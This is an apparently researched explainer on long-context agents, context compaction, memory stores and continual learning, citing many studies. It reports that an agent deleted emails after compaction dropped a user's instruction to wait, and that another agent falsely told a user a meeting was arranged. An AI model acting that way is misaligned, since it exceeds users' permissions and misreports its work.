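| Find one of eight similar items | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| Combine facts from many documents | Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.6% (32K) | 59.6% (200K) |
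| Combine facts from many documents | Qwen3 Coder 480B | 93.1% (32K) | 60.7% (200K) |

By OpenAI's figures, Astra has nearly solved a retrieval task that its predecessor failed about a quarter of the time. The announcement gives no comparable result for combining facts, and the two Qwen3 models are considerably older and weaker than Astra, so it is unclear whether Astra shares their weakness. Its good retrieval doesn't settle the question, because models can retrieve facts well and still struggle to combine them. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), models averaged above 80 on basic retrieval but only 57.7 on combining information scattered through a text.

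Unlike the two document studies, Huang and colleagues found that models' ability to find evidence declined most with length, while their ability to combine it declined less. This is probably because looking up a fact in one distinctive document is easy, whereas picking the right item from eight near-copies is hard at any length and gets harder with more text. Learning from examples held up well in some of the strongest models. On a task with many labeled examples and one new case to label, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 98.3% up to a million tokens and GPT-5.2 averaged 98.0%. Other models did much worse, and over that range the 26 models' scores differed more on this task than on any other. A strong model can probably overlook some examples and still label the case correctly when many others point to the same answer, but an agent looking for the one message that canceled an order fails if it overlooks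 that message.

Amodei suggested that "maybe" this loss of accuracy occurs because developers train a model mostly on shorter contexts than the ones they later let customers use. Long texts are expensive to train on, and even a full-length text gives a model little practice at relating distant tokens. A text of L tokens has L − d pairs that are d tokens apart, so a 128,000-token text has 127,000 pairs that are 1,000 tokens apart but only 1,000 pairs that are 127,000 apart. *long context*, a page of personal notes, cites a 2024 paper which found that Llama 3 could use only about half of its 128,000-token window.

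If this is the main cause, training more on long texts should fix the problem, and Astra's results are consistent with that. OpenAI hasn't said what it changed, though. Patel pointed out in the interview that using longer training texts would mean using fewer of them for the same amount of computing. There may also be other causes. Huang and colleagues found that models that write out their reasoning before answering generally lost less accuracy with length, but these models were also trained differently, so we can't tell from the comparison why they did better.

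### Compaction

When a task outgrows the context window, most harnesses use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. When the context reaches a set threshold, such as 80% of the window (about 102,000 tokens of 128,000), the harness pauses the agent and has a model summarize the history. The agent then continues from its original instructions, the summary and usually the latest exchange in full. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that the summary is 90–99% shorter than the history, and that two summaries of the same history may keep different things.

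At the next compaction, the model summarizes the first summary together with everything since. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) writes the history as Hₜ and the summary, which is the agent's only record of it, as Mₜ. The harness makes Mₜ₊₁ from Mₜ, so a detail that one summary omits is missing from all later ones unless it comes up again in the work.

Suppose the accounts agent has spent a morning paying invoices when its context fills up.

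| In the history | In the summary | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 2207 is for $1,480; the scan wrongly shows $1,840 | "Corrected one scanning error" | The agent rereads the scan and pays $1,840 |
| Restarting the scanner didn't help, but cleaning the glass did | "Scanner is working" | At the next fault, the agent restarts it again |
| "Don't pay Harlow until I've spoken to them" | "Next: pay the remaining suppliers" | The agent pays Harlow |

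Each line of the summary is true or reasonable. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries lose exact numbers and exceptions first because they favor general patterns. Better reasoning afterwards can't recover these details. The summary might have been identical if the manager had approved the payment to Harlow. *KVMem* (2026), which presents a system for keeping million-token workspaces available on a consumer graphics card, argues more generally that when two histories have the same summary, a model given only the summary can't tell which one occurred.

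*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely parallels the Harlow error. An agent running on GPT-OSS-120B was told to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. At 100,000 tokens the harness compacted the context, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not give it permission to delete anything. The agent never deleted an email before compaction in 100 sessions, but it did afterwards in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. When the user repeated that instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

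In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions of this kind into long histories, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. Many of these histories were stitched together from unrelated conversations, which may have made an early instruction look irrelevant. But even in real coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions that occurred naturally. Retention was much higher for histories of 10,000 tokens, at around 90% in one set. The best remedy was a separate program that extracted the user's standing instructions and attached them to every summary. This kept over 90% of the instructions without any change to the model.

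Other methods try to avoid summaries. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) has the agent label its steps as it works, so that the harness can remove finished steps whose results are already saved in files. OpenAI is introducing a feature for Astra in its coding tool, Codex, that lets the model keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows. This could recover the amount on invoice 2207, provided the agent recognizes that it needs to search. Search also works poorly when a task depends on everything that came before. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), agents solved puzzles in which every earlier clue mattered, and those that retrieved selected parts of the history did worse than those given all of it.

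### Agents that extend their own code

On long programming jobs, much of an agent's earlier work is preserved in the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to keep building on code they wrote themselves. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints, each of which adds a requirement. One problem begins with a program that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add two more languages, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, then three further languages. An agent that wrote its first version only for Python has to rework much of it.

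At every checkpoint the agent gets the new requirement and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. These include the tests from all previous checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of core features at 66.8% of checkpoints. Across the models, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as problems progressed, while the cost per checkpoint rose 2.2 times. Later requirements may be harder, so bad code may not explain all of the decline.

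Orlanski and colleagues therefore measured the code directly. They gave each function f a "mass":

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is the number of independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines. "Erosion" is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a program might have one 100-line function with a CC of 12 and four 25-line functions, each with a CC of 3. The large function has a mass of 120 and the small ones 15 each, so erosion is 120/180, or 0.67. The agents' code averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 public Python projects.

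Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, mostly because they added new cases to existing functions instead of reorganizing them. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step as in the public projects. This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, since a checkpoint adds a whole feature and a step in a public project can be a one-line fix.

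The missing conversation history may have contributed, because an agent that can't see why it chose a design has less reason to preserve it. The benchmark didn't test agents that kept their history, so the size of this effect is unknown. Telling agents to avoid bloated code helped from the start, and GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But its strict pass rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models tested, such instructions had little effect on how quickly the code got worse.

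## Notes, memories and skills carried between sessions

The agents in SlopCodeBench worked from their own earlier code but had no record of why they had written it that way. A file of notes could have given them that record, and many harnesses now carry such a file from one session to the next.

### The memory loop

Systems that learn through stored notes mostly run the same loop:

```
store = empty
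for each task:
    notes   = search(store, task)              # retrieve
    record  = act(model, task, notes)          # act, and keep a log
    outcome = check(record)                    # test result, verdict or correction
    lesson  = reflect(model, record, outcome)  # extract
    store   = revise(store, lesson)            # add, correct or delete
```

In the formula (θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e), s is the store, e is the record and outcome, and U is the last two lines. To reflect, the harness usually calls the same model again, shows it the record and the outcome, and asks what a future attempt should do differently. The outcome needs to be right, because if the agent records a failed job as a success, it stores the mistake as good practice.

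Systems differ most in what they store. The table gives an example of each kind of stored content for the accounts agent. The system prompt, in the last row, is the text a harness puts at the start of every session.

| What the store holds | Example | How the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw past case | The full log of fixing a duplicate payment in March | Reads it as a worked example |
| Written lesson | "If a supplier changes banks, phone them before paying" | Follows it as a rule |
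| User fact | "Dana signs for anything above $5,000" | Fills in what the user leaves out |
| Procedure or code | A script that matches invoices to orders | Runs it |
| Evolving system prompt | Standing instructions, revised after each batch of work | Reads it in every session |

A raw case keeps everything that happened, but it is long, and the agent has to work out which parts matter each time it uses the case. Condensing the case into a written lesson makes it shorter, but the model may pick the wrong parts to keep.

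### From Reflexion to ACE

Reinforcement learning uses a failed attempt to adjust the weights. Reflexion (2023) instead had the agent write down why it thought the attempt had failed, then read this before trying again. The idea still works with newer models. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) ran Reflexion with Gemma 4 31B on household chores in a text-based world, and success rose from 72.7% to 98.0%.

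Voyager, from the same year, had an agent play Minecraft and save working routines as code, so later routines could build on earlier ones. A saved routine does the same thing every time it runs, whereas the model has to interpret a written lesson each time it reads it.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied reflection to the agent's standing instructions. The method keeps a pool of versions of a prompt. In each round it picks one, runs the agent on a small batch of training tasks, and shows a model the full record along with any feedback in words, such as a compiler's error message. The model then proposes a revised prompt. If the revision scores higher than the original on the batch, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate set of tasks.

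To choose which prompt to revise, GEPA finds the best prompts for each task in the separate set, drops any prompt that another one outclasses overall, and picks among the rest in proportion to how many tasks they lead. A prompt that leads on six tasks is three times as likely to be picked as one that leads on two. Always revising the prompt with the best average could trap the search in one approach. Under GEPA's method, a prompt with a mediocre average can still be picked if it handles one unusual task better than any other prompt, so its contents can carry over into new prompts.

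In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, one prompt began as a single line asking for a search query, given a question and a summary of the first document found. GEPA turned it into a page of advice. For example, if the question is about a region and the first document gives the population of a small parish within it, the advice is to search for the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". They report that GEPA achieved better average results than GRPO from far fewer attempts.

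Repeated rewriting can also destroy what an agent has learned. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening with Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrites all its notes at every step. After 60 steps on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

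The ACE method keeps a list of short items and never rewrites the whole text. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. After a task, one call to the model draws lessons from the record, and another turns them into new items or corrections. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%, compared with 46.4% for GEPA. The list makes every prompt longer, but the server can reuse its KV cache for text that hasn't changed. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens came from the cache.

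### Memory in current products

Anthropic's memory tool lets the model create, read, update and delete memory files that remain available in later conversations, according to *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents with growing contexts. *Continual Learning Exam* reports that Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex have built-in procedures for memories and skills. The developer sets these procedures, and the agent chooses what to save and reuse within them.

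*Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, from the industry newsletter Gradient Flow, counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on some version of the loop. It expects cautious versions to spread first, in which the system proposes a change to its notes or instructions and a person approves it. The argument is mostly about maintenance. A failure now tends to lead to a one-off prompt edit, whereas the loop can turn it into a corrected instruction and a test that later changes must pass. This is plausible, but the newsletter offers no measurements.

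### A test at a simulated bank

*Learning on the Job* measured how much such a store helps an agent that meets the same situations repeatedly. Its authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. They used 97 banking tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by GPT-5.2 and uses tools that change the bank's database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

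The agent starts with no knowledge of the bank's rules and has to search about 700 policy documents for them. Even when the harness puts the right documents directly in the prompt, the best models complete only about 40% of the tasks. In the new experiment, every agent could search the documents, and some also had a memory. Each agent went through all 97 tasks four times.

In the "experience" condition, the agent was told only whether each result was correct. After a success, it saved a rule of the form "WHEN this situation THEN this action". After a failure, it could save only a warning against what it had done, because it wasn't shown the right action. In the "instruction" condition, after a failure the agent also received the correct sequence of actions and a list of where its own had differed, and it wrote its rule from those. The harness rejected any of these rules that left out an important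 value, such as the name of a card. In both conditions, the agent could write to memory only after the conversation, once it had the result, and could read memory only by choosing to search it.

| Model | Memory | Average success | Tasks solved at least once | Solved again in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 | 61% |
| Mistral Large | Experience | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
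| Mistral Large | Instruction | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | Store built by Sonnet 5 | 28.9% | 51 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Instruction | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Store built by Mistral Large | 31.4% | 46 | 78% |

The success rates are averages over all four rounds. In the first round, Mistral Large solved 6 tasks without memory, 5 with experience and 9 with instruction. These counts are too close to tell apart. By the fourth round, it solved 14 with experience and 23 with instruction. Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, and with instruction it rose from 26 tasks to 48.

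In the last column, experience did better than instruction, probably because it mostly preserved solutions that the agent had found for itself, while instruction gave the agent rules for tasks it could not otherwise solve. The gap may therefore not mean that lessons from experience stick better. The 65% for instruction is hardly better than the 61% of solved tasks that Mistral Large solved again in the next round without any memory, because its successes were concentrated in a few easy tasks.

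In the fourth round of the instruction condition, Mistral Large still failed 74 of the 97 tasks, although it had received the correct actions after every earlier failure. A correct note was therefore not enough, because the agent also had to search at the right moment, recognize the situation when a customer described it differently, and carry out every step.

Mistral Large did best, at 28.9%, when it read the finished store from Sonnet 5's instruction run. Part of the advantage over using its own store was that the borrowed one was full from the first round, while its own began empty. A fairer comparison is the 23.7% it reached with its own store in the fourth round. The borrowed store also helped because Sonnet 5 had solved, at least once, 49 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory. With Sonnet 5's notes, Mistral Large succeeded in 31% of its attempts at those tasks. Notes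 from Mistral Large, the weaker model, also helped Sonnet 5, by almost seven points.

These gains come from repeating the same 97 tasks, so the store could be just a list of answers. The paper replies that the simulated customers behave differently each time and that the rules help a model that didn't write them. Both points are fair, but the lessons still seem to have narrow uses. In the first round, agents with memory did about as well as those without, even though the store held lessons from dozens of other tasks by the end of the round. The results also come from only one run of each condition.

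### Wrong lessons drawn from one case

An agent often learns only whether a run succeeded, though the run may contain dozens of actions. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* that any lesson from the run is therefore partly a guess about which action made the difference. In one of their household tasks, the agent had a stored rule that the job was done once the object was beside a lit lamp. The log from which the rule was drawn contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule, so it followed the rule and failed a task that it could solve without memory.

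Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures of this kind, all on tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. They used a language model to compare each failed run with one of the successful runs and name the cause.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The note was wrong | 70 |
| The note was right but didn't apply to this task | 41 |
| The note was right but the agent misused it | 45 |
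| The agent followed one note and missed a better one | 28 |
| No link to any note | 171 |

Nearly half of the failures had no visible connection to memory. Agents vary from run to run, and when the researchers reran theirs without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had mostly solved before.

Their remedy, WikiTrace, links every lesson to a short diagnosis of the run behind it and to the full log. The prompt tells the agent to open these when a lesson is vague, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with lessons alone and 90.2% with both lessons and links. *MemDoctor* (2026), which traces wrong answers to the stage of the memory loop that caused them, also supports keeping the evidence. A wrong value planted in memory raised the failure rate by 68 points when nothing else in memory supported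 the right answer, but by only 10 points when other records or images did.

An agent that deletes a wrong lesson may produce it again when it later reflects on its logs, because the lesson influenced the actions recorded there. Wang and colleagues, who reran Reflexion on newer models, call this error reproduction, though their evidence is an association between earlier and later faulty lessons. They tried storing only the logs, writing new guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. Averaged over three models and three sets of tasks, agents succeeded 40.6% of the time without memory, 49.0% with stored lessons, 53.5% with stored logs and 59.9% with disposable guidance. The version with disposable guidance also learned which of four ways of using the logs suited each task, so discarding the guidance may not account for all of the gain.

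Bad lessons seem to harm weaker models' performance more. In the same study, a method called ExpeL, which keeps a running list of rules, raised Gemma's success rate on the household chores from 72.7% to 96.7% but cut Llama 4 Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

Poor feedback has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues also tested ACE on labeling items in financial reports, where no error message reveals a wrong label. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when ACE received the correct answer after each item, but fell to 67.3% without the answers.

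### Notes that have gone out of date

A lesson that an agent has saved can also go out of date. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built small calendar, task-list and mail services and changed one detail of each without warning. In one case, an agent had scheduled a meeting by putting the participants in a field named `attendees`. The researchers then renamed the field `guests`. For the next meeting, the agent used `attendees` again, although the tool description it was given listed `guests`. The service ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that everything was arranged.

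Experience helped and harmed agents most when the documentation was incomplete, for example when it listed priorities from 1 to 4 without showing which end was urgent. Across six models, agents with no experience of the service succeeded 63% of the time, those with valid experience 100%, and those with outdated experience 23%. Agents with any experience searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. Mirtaheri and colleagues had seen the same habit in agents that replayed earlier attempts. The habit also got worse with practice. With complete documentation, success after a change was 46% for agents that had done one earlier task and 26% for those that had done ten.

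In these runs the experience was still in the conversation, and agents scored 53 points lower with outdated experience than with valid experience. The gap was 20 to 30 points when they carried the experience over in a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script. Agents with notes also consulted the documentation more often. The full record of past work is more useful than a summary while nothing changes, but it seems to make it harder for agents to change old habits.

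Xu and colleagues tried several remedies, mostly with the experience in the conversation.

| Added to the task | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Notice that the service has changed | 50% | – |
| "Read the documentation", in the system prompt | 29% | – |
| "Read the documentation", in the request | 99% | 25% |
| "Check the stored result", in the request | 91% | 69% |

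The agents obeyed the system prompt on their first task and then almost never on the next one, when they treated the service as familiar. Checking the result was the only remedy that helped much with both kinds of documentation, but it took more than twice as many model calls. The researchers tested the worst case, in which changes produce no error. A service that rejected unknown fields would have alerted the agent at once, though a reversed priority scale would still have gone unnoticed.

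Tests of memory can easily miss this problem because many researchers write the agent's history themselves, and a careful researcher may include a step in which the agent checks its work. When the history included this step, agents copied the checking too, and they succeeded after a change 88% of the time instead of 46%.

### Retrieval misses

A note helps only if the search finds it. Searches usually match a note's wording or meaning to the current request, so a note about "K4 faults" might not turn up when a user writes that paper is stuck in the tray. Spark tries to prevent this by storing each lesson with the question a future agent would probably ask. The agent must also remember to search, and the harness in the bank experiment reminded it at the start of every conversation.

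Of the failures that Lee and colleagues examined, 28 (8%) were cases in which an agent missed a better note, which gives a rough idea of the scale of the problem. That count excludes cases where the agent found no note and failed for lack of one. In tests with deliberately introduced errors, *MemDoctor* correctly located 71% of retrieval misses after the fact and recovered from 69%.

### Skills that an agent can describe but not perform

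Sometimes an agent has the right information in its context and still does the job badly, as in the 45 cases of misuse in the study by Lee and colleagues. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle objects in a simulated environment, examined 400 failures by GPT-5.4-mini. In some, the agent chose the right object and container, then tried to put the object in without opening the container. This evidence is indirect, because the agents had their whole history in context instead of notes. Errors in using that history were also the main problem in three of the four groups of tasks.

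Saving the procedure as code, as Voyager did, avoids the problem when a program can do the whole job. A script that matches invoices to orders performs every step the same way each time. It can still go out of date. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, 92% of the notes that agents saved alongside their scripts recorded the old form of the interface. Code is also little help with a skill like the video editing Patel described. Gradient Flow reports that some startups hope to build this kind of judgment into the system itself, because even an experienced employee could never fully write it into a prompt.

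## Why training on new material damages old abilities

If nobody can write a skill down, a model can only learn it through changes to its weights. Developers can keep training a finished model with the same methods that produced it, but all its abilities depend on the same weights, so training that improves one ability can ruin others. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-8B on nutrition reduced the share of queries unrelated to food that it acknowledged from 99.6% to 10.7%.

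### Forgetting in a model with two weights

A model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show how catastrophic forgetting happens. Task A needs w₁ + w₂ = 2, and task B needs w₁ = 0. Training reduces a loss, which here is half the squared error on each task:

L_A = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²  and  L_B = ½w₁²

The model has learned task A, and its weights are (1, 1). A developer now trains it on B alone. Training lowers w₁ to 0 but leaves w₂ at 1, because L_B doesn't contain w₂. The model now solves B, but its weights add up to 1 instead of 2, so it fails A.

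The weights (0, 2) would have solved both tasks, but training on B alone did not reach them because nothing in L_B pushes w₂ upward. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, so it minimizes L_A + L_B. As w₁ falls, the growing error on A pushes w₂ up, and training ends at (0, 2).

### Protecting the important weights

Replay requires the old examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the stored examples grow in proportion. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the loss of the new task:

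L = L_B + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ is its importance to A, and λ is the strength of the penalty. A weight's importance is roughly how sharply the loss on A rises when only that weight changes. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

With equal importance and λ = 1, the two-weight model minimizes ½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)². The last term keeps w₂ at 1, and the other two balance at w₁ = 0.5.

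| Training | Final weights | Task A: w₁ + w₂ (needs 2) | Task B: w₁ (needs 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| B alone | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| B with equal penalty | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B with replay of A | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

The penalty leaves the model half wrong on both tasks. A stronger penalty only shifts error from A to B, since w₁ stops at λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, the model misses A by 0.25 and B by 0.75. Measuring importance properly doesn't help here either, because both weights matter equally to A. EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, so the penalty can't account for how raising w₂ would make up for lowering w₁.

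EWC works when the new task can use weights that the old one doesn't need. Suppose a third weight, w₃, starts at 0 and doesn't affect A, and B now needs w₁ + w₃ = 0. EWC holds w₁ at 1 and lets w₃ move freely to −1, which solves both tasks. A penalty that treated all three weights as equally important would leave each task with an error of 1/3.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same contrast in real networks. They trained a network on handwritten digits, then on the same digits with the pixels shuffled in a fixed way, then on further versions with different shuffles. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier versions. Penalizing changes to all weights equally kept it from learning new versions properly. With EWC, it learned many versions with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title. They confirmed that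 EWC greatly reduces forgetting and found that it slightly slows learning of new tasks.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning anything new. This problem, called loss of plasticity, is separate from forgetting. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes tests that isolate it. The researchers paired up 1,000 classes of pictures to make small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on one pair, tested it on new pictures from that pair, and moved on to the next. They never retested old pairs, and later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well.

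The networks scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model or worse, even though a linear model has no hidden layers. In another experiment, a network learned to recognize five classes of pictures, then ten, and so on up to 100, while continuing to train on the old ones. It ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100, so replay doesn't solve this problem.

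One likely cause is that many units stop responding. A common type of unit outputs zero and passes back no training signal whenever its total input is negative. If this happens on every example, ordinary training can't revive the unit. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at each step. It preserved plasticity over thousands of tasks. A penalty that keeps all weights small also worked in many cases.

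The evidence for language models is thin, partly because a systematic study would require many expensive training runs. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million weights on multilingual text and measured how well they could still learn from Vietnamese text. Models across this range lost plasticity. The loss began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. Plasticity loss also occurred when the mix of training text stayed the same. Llama 3.1 70B has over 200 times as many weights as the largest of these models, so it is unclear how soon a current model would be affected. Developers can avoid the problem by training a new model from scratch, which costs millions of dollars.

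### Replay, adapters and sparse updates

Developers have several remedies for forgetting in language models, and each has a drawback. Replay is effective, but the amount of old material to rehearse grows as the model is trained on more. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model also usually lacks the original training data to replay.

Marek, Cho, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, replace stored data with text the model generates itself. Before the new training starts, the model writes samples that resemble its original training data. During training, a penalty discourages changes in its predictions on those samples. This nearly eliminated forgetting in their tests and allowed a high learning rate, meaning large training steps. Without replay, low learning rates also reduced forgetting but needed many more steps.

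Low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and a width of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing BA restores the original model exactly. While the adapter is in use, however, it affects every input, including those for old tasks, so the model can still forget. The small number of trainable weights also limits how much it can learn.

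Sparse memory fine-tuning tries to change only the weights that store the new material. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a million memory slots, of which each token uses at most 128. When a batch of new text arrives, the method counts how often the batch uses each slot and gives slot i the score

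(i's share of all slot uses) × log[(N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1)]

where N is a number of batches of ordinary text, 1,000 in the experiment, and nᵢ is how many of them use slot i. A slot that every ordinary batch uses scores zero, because log(1,001/1,001) = 0. Such a slot probably handles something general, like grammar. Training changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model as it was.

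After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11% with the sparse method, 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning. The LoRA and full fine-tuning figures depend heavily on the settings. Lin and colleagues trained the sparse method with a different optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. When they gave LoRA the same optimizer, one run raised its score on the new facts from 0.36 to 0.58 and lowered its score on the general questions from 0.14 to 0.09, a drop of about a third. The sparse method still learned more, scoring above 0.7 on the new facts.

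The main drawback is that the model needs memory layers, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models and reports minimal forgetting. Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning, and an agent could look facts up instead. It is not yet known whether a skill like debugging can be confined to a few hundred memory slots.

### Training on the model's own outputs

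On-policy training uses outputs that the model has just produced. Reinforcement learning normally works this way, while supervised fine-tuning normally uses answers from people or other models. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B, with different settings, on math, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Among versions with similar scores on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their older abilities.

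The researchers explain this by how far training moves the model's outputs. They measure the distance with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of each output y before training (π₀) and after it (π):

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Suppose a model is shown a picture of an even digit, and any even digit counts as a correct answer. For a picture of a 4, it currently answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with 0.2 and "7" with 0.2. If it trains on its own correct answers, the probabilities become 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8", and the KL divergence from the original is 0.22. If the training data instead labels every even digit "8", the probability of "8" becomes 1 and the divergence is 1.61. Both trained versions always answer correctly, but the second no longer answers "4", the digit in the picture.

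Shenfeld and colleagues tested a small network on a task of this kind after teaching it to recognize clothing as well. KL divergence on the digits, with π and π₀ swapped, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34–58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. The team also worked out which correct digit labels were closest to the network's existing outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting seems to depend on the answers the model trains on rather than the training algorithm.

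Reinforcement learning has its own drawbacks. It needs a reward, such as a test result or users' reactions in deployment, and it can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never gives.

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) needs only worked examples. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both student and teacher. The student answers a question. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, receives the same question with an expert's answer. Training moves the student's probability for each token in its own answer toward the teacher's. The student thus learns to do what the teacher can do, but without the example. On the tool task, putting an example in the context raised the model's success rate from 42% to 100%. With the example, its outputs were about half as far from the original model's as those of a conventionally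 fine-tuned model.

The table gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the average on six tests of older abilities, for Qwen2.5-7B.

| New task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 / 65.5 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

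SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Its results depend on how well the model learns in context. On the chemistry questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points higher with a 7-billion-weight model and seven points higher with a 14-billion-weight model.

On-policy training doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. *iSDFT* (2026) cites an experiment in which on-policy self-distillation increased forgetting. Repeatedly training a model on its own writing, whether on-policy or not, can also make it produce nonsense or repeat the same text. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) screened out models that gave nonsensical answers more than 5% of the time.

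### Why another model's outputs do more damage

Training a model on a more capable model's answers can damage its existing abilities. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) started with GPT-4.1 answers that displayed a trait such as concern for animal welfare. Either GPT-4.1 or the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B then rewrote them, and Qwen3.5-4B trained on the results. It kept more of its ability on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, when it trained on its own rewrites, but training on GPT-4.1's rewrites produced the trait more strongly. Since using the stronger model's rewrites didn't remove the damage, the result suggests that the damage occurs because the training text differs from the trained model's own writing.

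A correct answer can be worded in many ways, but a fixed example contains only one. *TMS* (2026) points out that ordinary fine-tuning therefore penalizes a model for wording an equally good answer differently, and proposes a training method that avoids this. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that this penalty can cause forgetting even if every example is correct. Fitting the style of the examples shifts the boundary between answers, so some old questions end up on the wrong side.

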